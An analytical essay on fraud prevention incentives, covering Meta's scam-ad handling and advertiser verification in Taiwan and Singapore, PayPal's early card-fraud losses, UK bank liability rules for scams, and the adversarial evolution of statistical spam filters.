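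Neither suit has yet produced a reported ruling on whether its allegations are true. A Meta spokesperson told the Mountain View Voice that the company disputes Santa Clara's claims and plans to fight them. Private plaintiffs have had mixed results. Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action over investment scams that Meta's AI tools had allegedly helped. The judge found that federal securities law barred the state-law claims, and so did not have to consider what Meta could have done.

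The suits should not count as separate confirmations of what Reuters reported, because they rely heavily on the same stories. The most useful independent evidence in the County of Santa Clara's complaint comes from two research groups. Reset Tech, a non-profit, studied ads for false cures on Facebook and found that Meta had left up about a third of those the group flagged. The Tech Transparency Project identified 63 scam advertisers that Meta had approved to run political ads, and 30 of them went on advertising after Meta had removed some of their ads for breaking its rules. One posted 59 copies of a single scam ad. Meta took most of them down but let the advertiser upload the ad again, although it is not difficult to recognise an exact copy of an ad one has just removed. But all 63 advertisers had passed a special approval process before they ran their ads, so a check that Meta did carry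 out had failed to stop them.

If either case reaches trial, lawyers will be able to demand the internal documents themselves, including any tests of the fraud scores' accuracy and any records of the measures Meta shelved. The China figures are likely to be the plaintiffs' strongest evidence that Meta could have greatly reduced the harm, since they describe something it did. They are not evidence that Meta could have ended the harm, because even at the team's best, 9% of Meta's revenue from China still came from banned ads, which at 2024 sales is about $1.7 billion a year.

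## Identity checks for advertisers in Taiwan, Singapore and at Google

Meta's staff expected that if they closed Chinese accounts running banned ads, the advertisers would continue from other accounts. An identity check makes that harder. According to Interaksyon's *Meta created 'playbook' to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), a reprint of a December 2025 Reuters investigation, a person has needed only a user account to buy most ads on Meta's platforms, and opening one takes an email address or phone number plus a name and birthdate that Meta may never confirm. A banned fraudster can therefore sign up again. If Meta knows who its advertisers are, it can ban a person or company instead of an email address. It still has to catch the first scam, but it can then refuse the same fraudster without recognising each new scam.

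Suppose a fraudster makes $100 a day after paying for ads, and the platform takes five days to ban each account, so each account earns $500. If new accounts cost nothing, the fraudster will keep opening them, even if the platform cuts the time to a ban to one day. Now suppose an identity check forces the fraudster to spend $200 on a usable identity for each account. The fraudster still makes $300 per account if bans take five days, but loses $100 if they take one. In this example, neither the check nor faster detection is enough alone, but together they make the fraud unprofitable.

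### Rented accounts and forged papers

Fraudsters can get round an identity check by forging documents, stealing an account, or paying someone with a clean record to lend their account. Theft can be very effective because the thief can also exploit the owner's reputation. A Reuters story reprinted by The Pulitzer Prizes describes a Royal Canadian Air Force recruiter whose hijacked Facebook account promoted a cryptocurrency scam, which took C$40,000 from a former colleague. The scam used ordinary posts, not paid ads, but a thief who takes over a verified advertiser's account also benefits from its verification.

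Lending accounts is common enough that Singapore has legislated against it. Under the new laws described in The Star's *Online account mules face jail under Singapore's new anti-scam laws* (2026), people who supply criminals with accounts on services such as TikTok, Telegram and Facebook can go to jail. The threat of jail should raise the price of a borrowed identity, at least when the lender lives in Singapore.

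Shared agency accounts, like those in China, create another gap, because checking the agency reveals little about its clients. *Updating Our Transparency Requirements for Ad-Buying Solutions* (Medina, 2026) announces a Meta rule against combining several advertisers in one ad account, though Meta allows exceptions. Some fraudsters will also pass identity checks honestly, because a properly registered company can show genuine papers and then sell fake medicine. A platform therefore also has to act on what its verified advertisers do.

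### Six weeks and $2 billion

Reuters reported that Meta internally estimated it would need less than six weeks to introduce universal verification (an identity check for every advertiser) in any country where it operates. Meta estimated that the whole programme would cost about $2 billion, and that it might also lose up to 4.8% of its revenue by blocking advertisers who remained unverified.

The six-week figure is credible because Meta has done similar things. It began requiring identity documents and a confirmed US address from political advertisers in 2018. According to Meta's *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Advertisers Targeting Users in India* (2025), the company began rolling out checks on investment advertisers in India on 26 June 2025 and planned to start enforcing them as early as 28 July, 32 days later. Those checks cover only one type of ad, however, and the six-week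 figure is for a single country, so a worldwide rollout could take longer.

The $2 billion is about 1.2% of Meta's 2024 revenue and less than 3% of the $72 billion maximum that the company planned to invest in 2025. The possible loss of revenue is much larger, at $7.9 billion a year. Verified advertisers supplied 55% of ad revenue in 2024, and unverified ones supplied the other 45%. If blocking advertisers who failed to verify reduced total revenue by 4.8%, Meta would lose roughly a ninth of its revenue from unverified advertisers. Some of the lost revenue would be income from scams, which Meta says it does not want.

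A check also makes most sense where fraud is common, as it seems to have been among new advertisers. In 2022 Meta's staff found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products. The last category includes businesses that are bad but not fraudulent, so the share of fraudsters was lower, though probably still far above the 1% in the earlier worked example. Stone said the company routinely disables such accounts, some on the day they are created.

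A company that verifies advertisers for Google quoted Meta a price of at least $20 per advertiser, which one internal Meta document described as too expensive. Stone said Meta turned the vendor down because its process took too long, regardless of price. Managers also feared that universal checks would reduce sales of a package of verification and customer support that Meta offers for up to $349.99 a month. None of these objections suggests that Meta was unable to check identities.

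### Google's longer programme

Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of them. Google competes directly with Meta and sells ads worldwide, so this showed that a company could verify nearly all its advertisers and still run a large advertising business. Meta's staff wrote in November 2024 that Google's approach was "recalibrating industry and regulatory expectations".

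Google's experience is weaker evidence of verification's effect on fraud. In April 2025, an internal Meta review of forums where fraudsters discuss their trade concluded that scams were easier to advertise on Meta than on Google, but it gave no reasons. Google also sells many of its ads against search terms, and those ads may suit different scams than ads in a Facebook feed do. Google took about five years to pass 90%, so worldwide verification may take years rather than weeks, although Google had no obvious reason to hurry.

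### Taiwan raises the price of refusal

Taiwan has 23 million people and is a small market for Meta. In 2023, after a sharp rise in ads for investment scams, Taiwan passed a law ordering platforms to verify advertisers of financial products. Regulators told Meta privately that they also wanted it to respond to fraud reports within 24 hours. They agreed to Meta's request for more time, but were not satisfied with how it dealt with the problem over the following months.

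In 2024 the regulators demanded that large platforms verify all advertisers. Meta's staff wrote that the company would be fined $180,000 for every unverified scam ad it ran. They calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's total profit in Taiwan, so it would be cheaper to leave the market. Meta then rushed to verify advertisers before the deadlines.

Meta had estimated that about 18% of its advertising in Taiwan, worth $342 million a year, broke its rules on false advertising or banned products, which implies total ad revenue there of about $1.9 billion a year. About 10,600 of Taiwan's per-ad fines would have taken all of that revenue. Because these fines grow with the amount of fraud on a platform, Meta could not treat them as a fixed cost of business, as it had treated the penalties it expected elsewhere. In the end, Taiwan fined Meta only about $590,000 in 2025, for four violations.

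Meta's compliance is better evidence of its ability than its own statements, because a company has reason to tell regulators that a task is very hard and to tell users that its tools work well. A large fine makes failure expensive, and a company that then does the task was evidently able to do it. Meta was also free to leave Taiwan and chose to stay, which suggests that it found the cost of complying acceptable. If it had tried hard to verify its advertisers and failed while losing money on every failure, that would have been strong evidence of inability. But the rule tested only whether Meta could check identities, and identity checks may prevent little fraud.

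### A fall of 29% or of 96%

Meta's own tests found that verifying advertisers immediately reduced scam ads by as much as 29% in the places that required it, including Taiwan and Singapore. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs reported much larger drops, telling Reuters that stricter regulations had cut investment scam ads by 96% and identity impersonation by 94%.

| | Meta's tests | Taiwan's ministry |
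|---|---|---|
| Ads counted | Scam ads | Investment scams and impersonation, separately |
| Reported fall | Up to 29% | 96% and 94% |
| Period | Immediately after the checks | About a year |
| Measure tested | Verification | All the stricter rules together |

The two sets of figures can both be right. Suppose investment and impersonation scams made up 30% of scam ads before the rules, and all other kinds stayed the same. A 95% fall in those two categories would reduce the total by 28.5%. Scammers may also have moved from fake investments to fake shops, which would reduce the ministry's two categories more than it reduced fraud overall.

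Some of the fall in the ministry's figures surely came from other measures. Taiwan also built an AI system to scan ads on Meta's platform, opened a portal where citizens can report fraud, and partnered with companies to detect scams. The effect of identity checks may also change over time, growing as fraudsters use up their supply of identities or shrinking if they learn to forge documents.

Another of Meta's analyses suggests a limit on what verification alone could achieve. Unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as those who submitted their details. If this compares total amounts, a third of the bad ads came from advertisers who had identified themselves, and removing every unverified advertiser would have cut the total by at most two-thirds. Each side also had an interest in its result. The ministry was defending its own rules, while Meta's staff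 had less reason to exaggerate in an internal test, so 29% is the better guide to the check's own short-run effect. However, the figure was given as "as much as" 29%, so it is the largest fall Meta found rather than the typical one.

### Where the blocked ads went

Even if the 29% fall in Taiwan was real, it would overstate the worldwide benefit. Meta lets advertisers target several countries with the same campaign. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the ads more often to people in the campaign's other countries. Staff wrote in March 2025 that the revenue was "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", and that the harm would move the same way.

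Suppose a fraudster spends $1,000 a day on ads, split evenly between Taiwan and four other countries. Once Taiwan requires an identity check, the fraudster moves Taiwan's $200 to the other four, which now get $250 each instead of $200. The fraudster's ads disappear from Taiwan and increase by 25% in the other four, and total spending does not change. A researcher who compared Taiwan with the other four would overestimate the effect of the rule, because the rule had increased fraud there.

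In this case the fraudster did not have to adapt to the change or even notice it, because Meta's software moved the money elsewhere. Meta could have held such a campaign in every country until the advertiser passed a check. Fraudsters would soon have learned to leave Taiwan out of their campaigns, but they would at least have had to start again.

A verification rule in a single country is still worthwhile because its residents see fewer scams, but some of those scams move to people in other countries. Meta's staff concluded that checks had to be "enforced globally" to reduce fraud instead of moving it, and briefing notes prepared for Mark Zuckerberg warned that regulators in the newly affected countries would probably crack down as well. Rerouting also reduced what the national rules cost Meta, which recovered much of the lost revenue abroad. It could not do this under a worldwide check,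 so Taiwan's experience is limited evidence about the 4.8% estimate.

### Checking only the risky ones in Singapore

Singapore tried a milder rule first. Under the plan in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Provisions in the Online Criminal Harms Act on Codes of Practice*, Facebook had to verify only "risky" advertisers in the second half of 2024. If reports of scams from ads did not fall significantly, it would have to verify all advertisers by April 2025.

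Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said in March 2025 that Facebook had been unable to curb scam ads during the trial, according to The Star's *Facebook advertisers must verify their identities by end-June* (2025). The police figures were an imperfect measure of the checks, because they also included scams in unpaid posts, while Meta checked only those who paid for ads. The ministry's *Assessment of Carousell and Meta Enhanced Verification Measures under the E-Commerce Code* welcomed Meta's decision to verify every Facebook advertiser by the end of June.

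Selective identity checks are likely to disappoint because the platform must first detect which advertisers are risky, and identity checks were supposed to make it less dependent on that detection. A fraudster who looks like an ordinary small shop can avoid being checked at all.

Singapore has since gone further. *Social media platforms must verify advertisers' identities under new Singapore code* (Chee, 2026) reported that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok must check advertisers against government-issued records by 31 January 2027 and block ads from financial firms without a Singapore licence. Matching names to official records should defeat many forged documents, but not borrowed identities. The police said scam cases on online services fell by 37% in 2025, after two earlier codes took effect, but those codes covered much more than advertisers' identities. Facebook still accounted for about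 18% of all scam cases in 2025, and Meta's deadline for verifying everyone fell halfway through that year.

Meta also still has many scam accounts and pages to detect in Singapore. CNA's *Meta takes action against 3.7 million scam-linked 'shell pages' and accounts* (2026) describes how Meta worked with the Singapore police on removals that targeted whole networks instead of single accounts.

### Keeping the rules away

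In most countries Meta has tried to avoid a mandate to verify advertisers. In 2024 its staff feared that Japan would impose one. They had noticed that Japanese regulators judged the company by searching its Ad Library, a public database of ads, so they found the search terms people in Japan used most, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the scams that appeared. Soon they went days without finding any. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not require verification.

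Stone said this was not misleading, because an ad deleted from the library also disappears from the platform. That is true of each deleted ad, but the regulators were using their searches to sample the platform's ads, and Meta cleaned up that sample much more thoroughly than the rest. Meta itself acted as an adaptive opponent by changing what the regulators would find.

Meta added the method to a "general global playbook". Carrier Management, a trade magazine that reprinted the Reuters investigation, lists the other steps. A year before an expected rule, Meta offers voluntary verification and asks for time to see whether it works. Six months later, it requires checks of "new and risky" advertisers. If a general mandate comes anyway, it asks for an extension. Stone disputed that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation. In late 2024, staff considered voluntarily verifying all advertisers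 and planned to announce it in the first half of 2025, but the company's leaders changed their minds.

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, lists advertiser verification as one way for Meta to fix its handling of scam ads. If the Commission confirms the finding, it can fine Meta up to 6% of worldwide turnover, or about $12 billion on 2025 revenue. That is slightly more than Meta's highest estimate of the first-year cost of verification worldwide. Meta "firmly" rejected the finding and pointed to its existing use of verification, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026).

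Meta's policy staff boasted of having stalled regulation in Britain and elsewhere, although a British regulator had linked Meta's products to 54% of payment scam losses in 2023. *Check My Ads Launches Campaign Pressing Platforms to Curb Online Scams* (2026) reported that campaigners in the United States are promoting a model state bill that would require identity checks before an advertiser can run ads. If only a few states adopt it, scam ads will be displaced to the others, as happened when Taiwan required checks.

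### "Not a silver bullet"

Meta's position has changed somewhat. Meta (2026) announced in March that verified advertisers would bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%. This target is a share of revenue, whereas Google's 90% was a share of advertisers. A few large companies can supply most of a platform's revenue, so Meta could reach its target without checking the large majority of its advertisers. At 2025 levels, the remaining 10% of revenue would be almost $20 billion a year, more than Meta's broad estimate of its income from scams and banned goods in 2024.

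Meta says the exempt advertisers will be low-risk businesses, "like your local ice cream shop", and that it will check the highest-risk categories. The checks may therefore cover more of the fraud than the revenue figure implies. But this approach has the same weakness as Singapore's first rule, because Meta has to identify the risky advertisers before it checks them.

Stone replied to demands for universal checks by saying that verification is "not a silver bullet" and "works best in concert with other, higher-impact tools". Both claims are right. Verification that cuts scam ads by at most 29% leaves at least 71% of them, and fraudsters will get better at borrowing identities. Checks are also worth more when the platform bans fraudsters quickly. But if verification works best alongside other tools, that is a reason to use all of them, and hardly anyone had asked Meta to rely on verification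 alone.

If a worldwide check reduced Meta's 15 billion daily displays of higher-risk scam ads by 15%, about half the best result in its tests, people would see more than two billion fewer of them every day. Some of the fraud would move to other platforms, but Meta could not redirect the blocked ads to countries without checks, because there would be none.

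## Payment card fraud

When a scam ad succeeds, the victim or the victim's bank loses the money, and Meta keeps what the scammer paid for the ad. But when a thief uses a stolen card to pay through an online payment company, the company usually has to return the money itself. PayPal learned this in 2000, and within about a year it had cut its losses to less than half a percent of the money it handled, while organised criminals kept looking for new ways to steal from it.

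### PayPal's first chargebacks

PayPal launched in October 1999 to let people send money by email. New users could pay by credit card after giving a name, a street address and an email address. Thieves with stolen card numbers had usually bought computers and resold them. With PayPal, they could open accounts, send money to themselves or an accomplice, and withdraw it as cash. Two Russians took $100,000 this way, according to *Busting the Web Bandits*, a press article from the period.

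When a cardholder disputes a charge, the bank that issued the card can reverse it and reclaim the money from whoever accepted the payment, which is called a chargeback. In a talk published as Stanford eCorner's *Coping with Fraud* (2004), one of PayPal's founders recalled that they had never heard of chargebacks when they started. They saw none for six months and concluded that people were basically honest, but the first chargebacks typically take about that long to arrive. PayPal's quarterly payment volume grew ninefold between the first and third quarters of 2000, so by the time the company learned how much fraud it had, it was handling far more money.

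The losses below come from the prospectus that PayPal (2002) filed before going public. They are the amounts the company set aside each quarter for fraud and disputed payments.

| Quarter | Payments handled | Losses | Share of payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2000 | $249 million | $2.6 million | 1.04% |
| July–September 2000 | $423 million | $5.1 million | 1.21% |
| October–December 2000 | $544 million | $3.3 million | 0.61% |
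| January–March 2001 | $643 million | $3.1 million | 0.48% |
| April–June 2001 | $747 million | $2.4 million | 0.33% |
| July–September 2001 | $925 million | $4.2 million | 0.45% |
| October–December 2001 | $1,206 million | $5.1 million | 0.42% |

The founder recalled that the company was losing $12 million a month to fraud in June 2000. The prospectus gives $11.0 million for the whole of 2000 and is the more reliable source, because a company can be sued over false figures in a prospectus.

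Even the smaller losses threatened the business. In the first nine months of 2001, PayPal's fees came to 2.7% of the money it handled, and processing the payments cost 1.4%. Losses at the mid-2000 rate would have consumed nearly all of the remaining 1.3%. MasterCard also fined PayPal for excessive chargebacks and could have stopped it from accepting MasterCard cards.

PayPal responded with a program called IGOR, which looked for suspicious patterns in accounts and payments, and an antifraud team of 75. New users could send only $250 until they proved that they controlled a bank account by reporting the exact amounts of two deposits, each less than a dollar, that PayPal had made into it. Early versions of IGOR produced many false positives. According to an article excerpted in Boing Boing's *Terrific overview of PayPal and* (2001), staff acting on its warnings shut out many legitimate users,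 who could not get through to customer service and complained to the Better Business Bureau. PayPal then narrowed IGOR to the most suspicious patterns and staffed a large call centre.

Better detection does not explain the whole improvement. Credit cards funded 68% of payments by value in 2000 but only 51% in the first nine months of 2001, as more people paid from bank accounts. If all the losses had come from card payments, this shift alone would have lowered the loss rate from 0.87% to 0.65%, almost half of the actual fall to 0.42%. PayPal had encouraged the shift, partly because bank transfers were much cheaper to process.

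PayPal also did better against unauthorised card use than against dishonest sellers. Chargebacks for unauthorised use fell from 0.71% of payments in 2000 to 0.14% in the first nine months of 2001. Chargebacks from disputes with sellers, such as those who never delivered the goods, fell only from 0.40% to 0.25%. Both falls are somewhat overstated, because some disputes about 2001 payments had not yet come in. PayPal's record is less encouraging about scams than about stolen cards, because a scam advertiser is more like a dishonest seller, where the buyer is the real cardholder and means to pay.

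PayPal's success shows that a firm could control this kind of fraud in 2001, but not that any competent payment firm could have done so. *Busting the Web Bandits* lists three rival services that closed or shrank drastically in the face of fraud, including one owned by Bank One, a bank with plenty of experience in payments. PayPal's founder thought that its defences had helped to cause this, because criminals improved their methods against PayPal and then used them on its competitors.

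### How a payment company learns from disputes

When someone tries to pay by card, modern fraud-detection software compares the payment with the account's history and with known frauds, and estimates the probability that it is fraudulent. It must do this while the customer waits. A PayPal manager told MIT Technology Review's *Business Impact* that the company's system searched 16 years of users' history for thousands of features in less than a second. The company approves most payments and refuses those most likely to be fraudulent. Over the following weeks, cardholders read their statements and dispute charges they don't recognise. Each chargeback identifies a payment that the system wrongly approved. Engineers add these cases to the training data and retrain the model that scores new payments.

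A payment firm's own costs push it towards a low enforcement threshold, even if it ignores harm to the public. PayPal's average payment in 2001 was $50, on which it kept about 65 cents after processing costs. Refusing a good payment therefore cost it 65 cents, while approving a payment from a stolen card cost it $50. By the formula p* = B/(B + H), it should have refused any payment with a probability of fraud above 1.3%. The threshold should be higher if some customers leave for good when a payment is refused. If every such customer left and each was worth $20 in future profit, it would be about 29%. Both figures are far below the 95% threshold at which Meta bans advertisers.

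A threshold that low would still turn away many honest customers, so the company puts doubtful payments through an extra check. According to American Banker's *How PayPal is taking a chance on AI to fight fraud*, when PayPal's system flags legitimate customers, the company asks them questions to verify their identity, then feeds the outcome back into the model. This provides labels that chargebacks can't, because a refused payment never leads to a chargeback.

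PayPal told American Banker that combining AI with human analysts had halved its rate of false alarms. But a firm can also halve its false alarms by raising the threshold for flagging a payment, which lets more fraud through. The claim would be more informative with the share of fraud caught before and after the change. PayPal's losses seem to have stayed low as its models grew. Emerj's *Artificial Intelligence at PayPal* puts them at 0.18% of payments in 2018 and 0.12% in 2020, including chargebacks and the cost of its protection programmes.

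Chargebacks provide much better feedback than a platform gets about a scam ad. Cardholders have a strong reason to report a disputed charge because they expect to get their money back. The report goes through the bank to the company that approved the payment, and it identifies the exact transaction. If someone disputes a purchase made through a Facebook ad, the dispute goes to the seller's payment company, not Meta.

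Some chargebacks are wrong because buyers dispute purchases they regret or have forgotten. Chargebacks also arrive more slowly than clicks. PayPal said it usually incurred losses within 90 days of the payment, so a criminal can use a new method for up to three months before it shows up in the labels. Human investigators help during that gap because they can recognise a new scheme from a few cases.

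### Who paid for phantom withdrawals

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, was studying how liability affected bank fraud before PayPal existed. His paper *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993) examined "phantom withdrawals", in which money left a customer's account through a cash machine and the customer denied having taken it. In the United States, the bank had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless it could prove that the customer was cheating. This rule followed a court case, *Judd v Citibank*, in which the judge held that Citibank could not simply claim its systems were infallible. British banks did claim that their systems were infallible, and told customers who complained that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them.

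British bankers predicted a huge number of false claims if they adopted the American rule. US banks estimated that false claims by customers actually cost an average bank about $15,000 a year.

Anderson wrote in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that banks in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, where the customer had to prove the bank wrong, "became careless" and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. US banks spent less on security but had much less fraud. He argued from this comparison that trouble is likely wherever the people who could protect a system are not the ones who suffer when it fails.

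The comparison supports this less firmly than its fame suggests. British losses were never properly counted, because the banks kept no central record of complaints. In 1992 a minister said that errors affected at most two in three million cash-machine transactions. A lawsuit pushed the official figure up in stages to 1 in 34,000, and Anderson's own guess was 1 in 10,000, 150 times the minister's figure. Anderson was also advising the customers who were suing the banks, so he had unusual access to evidence, but it had been gathered for one side.

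The comparison also covers only a few countries, and they differed in more than their liability rules. Anderson himself noted that organised criminals in many countries ignored cash machines for years, and that losses jumped once they became interested. A country could have had little fraud because its criminals had not yet started targeting cash machines.

Anderson, in *Liability and Computer Security* (1994), found that US banks bought less protection than British banks, the opposite of what we would expect if liability makes banks careful. British banks used tamper-resistant hardware to protect customers' PINs, while most US banks relied on ordinary software. He concluded that British banks bought the hardware mainly so they could cite it when they fought claims. This explanation is plausible, but he proposed it after seeing the difference in spending. Anderson (2012), in *Security Economics*,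 recalled that the difference had puzzled him for years, until the economist Hal Varian suggested in 2000 that British banks had grown lazy because the law shielded them.

His evidence is stronger on how liability affects what happens inside a bank. British banks that dismissed complaints kept no record of which transactions customers had disputed. Dishonest employees could steal from customers' accounts knowing that the bank would blame the customer, and without those records nobody could see a pattern in the thefts. US banks had to pay each claim, so they had a reason to find out what had happened, and some installed cameras at their cash machines to do so. Liability probably made US banks guard better against fraud, but nobody can say by how much.

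### After the chip

The data on a magnetic stripe never changes, so a thief who copies it can make a working counterfeit card. The chip that replaced it produces a new code for each payment, which makes copying nearly useless. But the chip isn't used when a customer types the card number into a website, so criminals who could no longer use counterfeit cards in shops had good reason to use stolen numbers online.

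Payments in which nobody presented the physical card accounted for £423.5 million, or 71%, of the £594.9 million lost to UK card fraud in 2025, according to Business Quarter's *UK card fraud losses rise to £594.9m* (2026). These figures don't show how much of that fraud the chip displaced. People also buy far more online than they did when banks introduced chips, so online fraud would have grown anyway. Still, displacement did not cancel the benefits of better defences. Total card losses were slightly lower in 2025 than in 2019, when they were £620.6 million, even before adjusting for inflation.

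Criminals can also avoid the bank's checks by persuading the account's owner to make the payment. The British call this authorised push payment fraud, and it includes fake investments, fake shops and callers who pretend to be the police. The customer logs in with the right password from the usual phone, so most of the signs that reveal a thief are missing. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 losses from unauthorised payments fell by 2% from a year earlier, while losses from authorised payment fraud rose by 22%. Banks and other payment firms stopped £810.5 million of attempted unauthorised fraud in those six months, about 70% of the total attempted.

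### Britain makes payment firms refund victims

On 7 October 2024 Britain made payment firms liable for losses from many of these scams. If a customer is tricked into sending money to another British account, the customer's bank must normally refund up to £85,000, and the firm that received the money pays half of the refund. The bank can refuse a customer who was too careless, unless the customer was vulnerable. The rule does not cover payments abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges.

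This case is a better test of Anderson's argument than the cash machines were, because the same firms faced different rules before and after. Many large banks already refunded victims under a voluntary code. In 2023 the code's members returned 68% of what their customers lost, while other firms returned 17%. Firms that received stolen money had generally paid nothing. If liability matters, the firms outside the code should have changed most, and all firms should have become more careful about the accounts that receive scam payments.

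Both predictions held, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the Payment Systems Regulator, which introduced the rule. Firms outside the code more often described new investment, while members described refinements. At one firm, the prospect of paying refunds led the chief executive to review its defences. The firm then built new machine-learning models and began holding risky payments for review. It said its losses were about half its forecast.

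Losses to scams paid through Faster Payments, Britain's main system for instant transfers, were about 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a reduction of £73 million. Losses per million pounds sent fell from £181 to £116.

The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier had no control group. It found that fraud fell most at the firms that had had the most, and took this as a sign that the rule was working. But firms with unusually bad figures one year tend to do better the next anyway. The interviews and the pattern of new investment are more convincing, because they link the changes to the new liability. Frontier also could not yet judge the rule's effect on investment scams, which victims may take a long time to notice.

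Some of the fraud probably moved abroad. Losses from scam payments to foreign accounts, which the rule does not cover, rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. If the rule caused all of that increase, the increase offset more than half of the £73 million. Firms also spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration. After allowing for late reports and foreign losses, Frontier estimated the net benefit at between minus £4 million and £8 million a year. Both figures assume that the rule caused the entire rise in foreign losses, and neither includes the distress that victims avoided.

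The increase in early 2026 does not necessarily mean that the effect has worn off. The 22% figure comes from the industry body UK Finance, which counts scams when firms close the claim, not when the money leaves the account, and includes business customers and foreign payments. But delay is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because the number of cases also rose, by 25%, and 69% of them were purchase scams, which people usually notice within weeks. Frontier had already found that the number of scam payments rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mostly in small scams.

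Victims have clearly gained. In the rule's first 18 months, firms refunded 88% of the losses it covers, according to PSR (2026), and rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had been careless. Critics quoted by Payment Expert (2026) call the rule an "expensive refund mechanism" that does not stop scams at their source. The first-year fall suggests the rule does more than refund victims, but the critics are right about the source. In the first half of 2026, 58% of cases started on online platforms, and the rule does not require the platforms to pay any of the refunds.

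A fall of about a fifth suggests that payment firms had been doing less than they could. But most of the fraud continued even though the firms now had to pay for it, so much of it must be hard for a bank to stop at a reasonable cost. A bank sees only the payment, and by then the scammer may have spent weeks winning the victim's trust. Bank staff may have to persuade the customer over the phone not to pay.

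### Fraud that PayPal chose to accept

PayPal was willing to accept more fraud in return for more business, and never tried to eliminate it. In June 2001, when losses were at their lowest, it raised the limit for users who had not verified a bank account from $250 to $1,000, and warned investors that losses might rise. Losses rose the next quarter from 0.33% to 0.45% of payments, an increase of $1.7 million, while fee income rose by $10.2 million. The higher limit was not the only cause of either change, since PayPal also raised its prices in July and was growing quickly abroad.

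PayPal could make that trade-off sensibly because it paid for both kinds of mistake and learned within months how many it had made. Bank One's service also had to cover its own losses and received the same kind of chargebacks, so PayPal's skill made a difference too. But a skilled company would have had much less reason to use its skill if it did not pay for fraud, and without chargebacks it could not have told whether its defences were working. A company can also tolerate some card fraud, because a refund repairs most of the harm to the cardholder.

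## Email spam filtering

A payment company usually learns about fraud weeks after it happens, when it has to return someone's money. An email provider never has to refund anyone for spam, but its users recognise spam at a glance and can report it within seconds. Providers have used those reports, along with several other defences, to keep most inboxes usable for more than twenty years, even though spammers still send billions of messages a day.

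### Filters that counted words

Early spam filters mostly followed rules that programmers wrote by hand. Graham (2002) found in *A Plan for Spam* that blocking every message with the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam but also 1.2% of his legitimate mail. As he made his rules stricter, they blocked more legitimate mail. He got much better results with a program that learned which words distinguished spam from legitimate mail.

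The program started with about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 ordinary ones. By comparing how often a word appeared in each group, it estimated the probability that a message containing the word was spam, which was 97% for "sex" and 99% for "sexy". For each new message it took the fifteen words whose probabilities were furthest from 50% and combined them:

P = (p₁ × … × p₁₅) / [(p₁ × … × p₁₅) + (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − p₁₅)]

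With only the two words above, the formula gives (0.97 × 0.99) / (0.97 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.01), or 99.97%. It treats each word as independent evidence, which is wrong for words that tend to appear together, but the filter still worked well. The filter blocked messages that scored above 90%. Graham counted each word's appearances in legitimate mail twice to reduce the chance of blocking such mail.

Graham's filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate ones. By December, he counted more than 30 statistical filters. Statistical filtering was not new, but he told USENIX, a computing association, that earlier versions had worked badly enough to put people off.

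These filters did so well partly because spammers used a narrow range of sales language and had little reason yet to change it. Graham's own mail was also unusually easy to recognise. He wrote about programming, so a word like "Lisp" (a programming language) almost guaranteed that a message was legitimate. He knew that spammers would adapt, but expected his filter to push them into writing messages so bland that few people would respond. Spam would then become unprofitable, and they would stop sending it.

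### Nine innocent words

Many spammers found it easier to keep the sales pitch and add innocent words to it. This is clearer with a filter that adds scores instead of multiplying probabilities. A score of 0 means a message is equally likely to be spam or legitimate, and +4.0 means the odds are about 55 to 1 that it is spam.

Suppose the filter blocks every message that scores above 0, and an advertisement for pills scores +4.0. Each ordinary word the spammer adds, such as "meeting" or "Thursday", subtracts 0.5. Eight of these words bring the score to 0, so the message passes. The reader sees the same advertisement with some odd text underneath.

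Standard machine learning assumes that the data stay the same whatever model the engineers choose. With spam, the data depend on the filter, because spammers rewrite their messages to get past it. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) therefore formally modeled filtering as a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary.

In the experiments, Classifier gained 1 point for each message it sorted correctly and lost 1 for each spam message it let through. For each legitimate message it blocked, it lost 10, 100 or 1,000 points, depending on the experiment. Adversary gained 20 points for each spam message that got through and, in the simplest version, lost 1 point for each word it added. In the toy example, Adversary adds nine words because it loses 9 points and gains 20. A message that scored +12 would need 25 added words, so Adversary would lose more points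 than it gained and would leave the message unchanged.

Classifier moves first and trains on undisguised mail. Adversary then finds the changes with the lowest total penalty that will get each spam message through, and makes them if that penalty is below 20 points. Classifier responds with a new filter designed to account for those changes. When a message looks innocent, the new filter identifies the spam messages Adversary could have turned into it and counts their probabilities toward blocking it.

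Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics discussion list. The table shows how many spam messages got through when blocking a legitimate message carried a 10-point penalty.

| What the spammer did | Old filter | New filter |
|---|---|---|
| Changed nothing | 94 | not reported |
| Added words at a fixed price each | 481 | 93 |
| Added words priced by length | 477 | 94 |
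| Replaced words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The old filter went from missing a fifth of the spam to missing all of it. The new filter recovered almost completely when the spammer only added words, and it blocked no legitimate mail in those tests, while the old filter had blocked two messages. Dalvi and colleagues explained that spammers would hardly ever send undisguised spam, so a slightly suspicious message with no disguise is probably legitimate.

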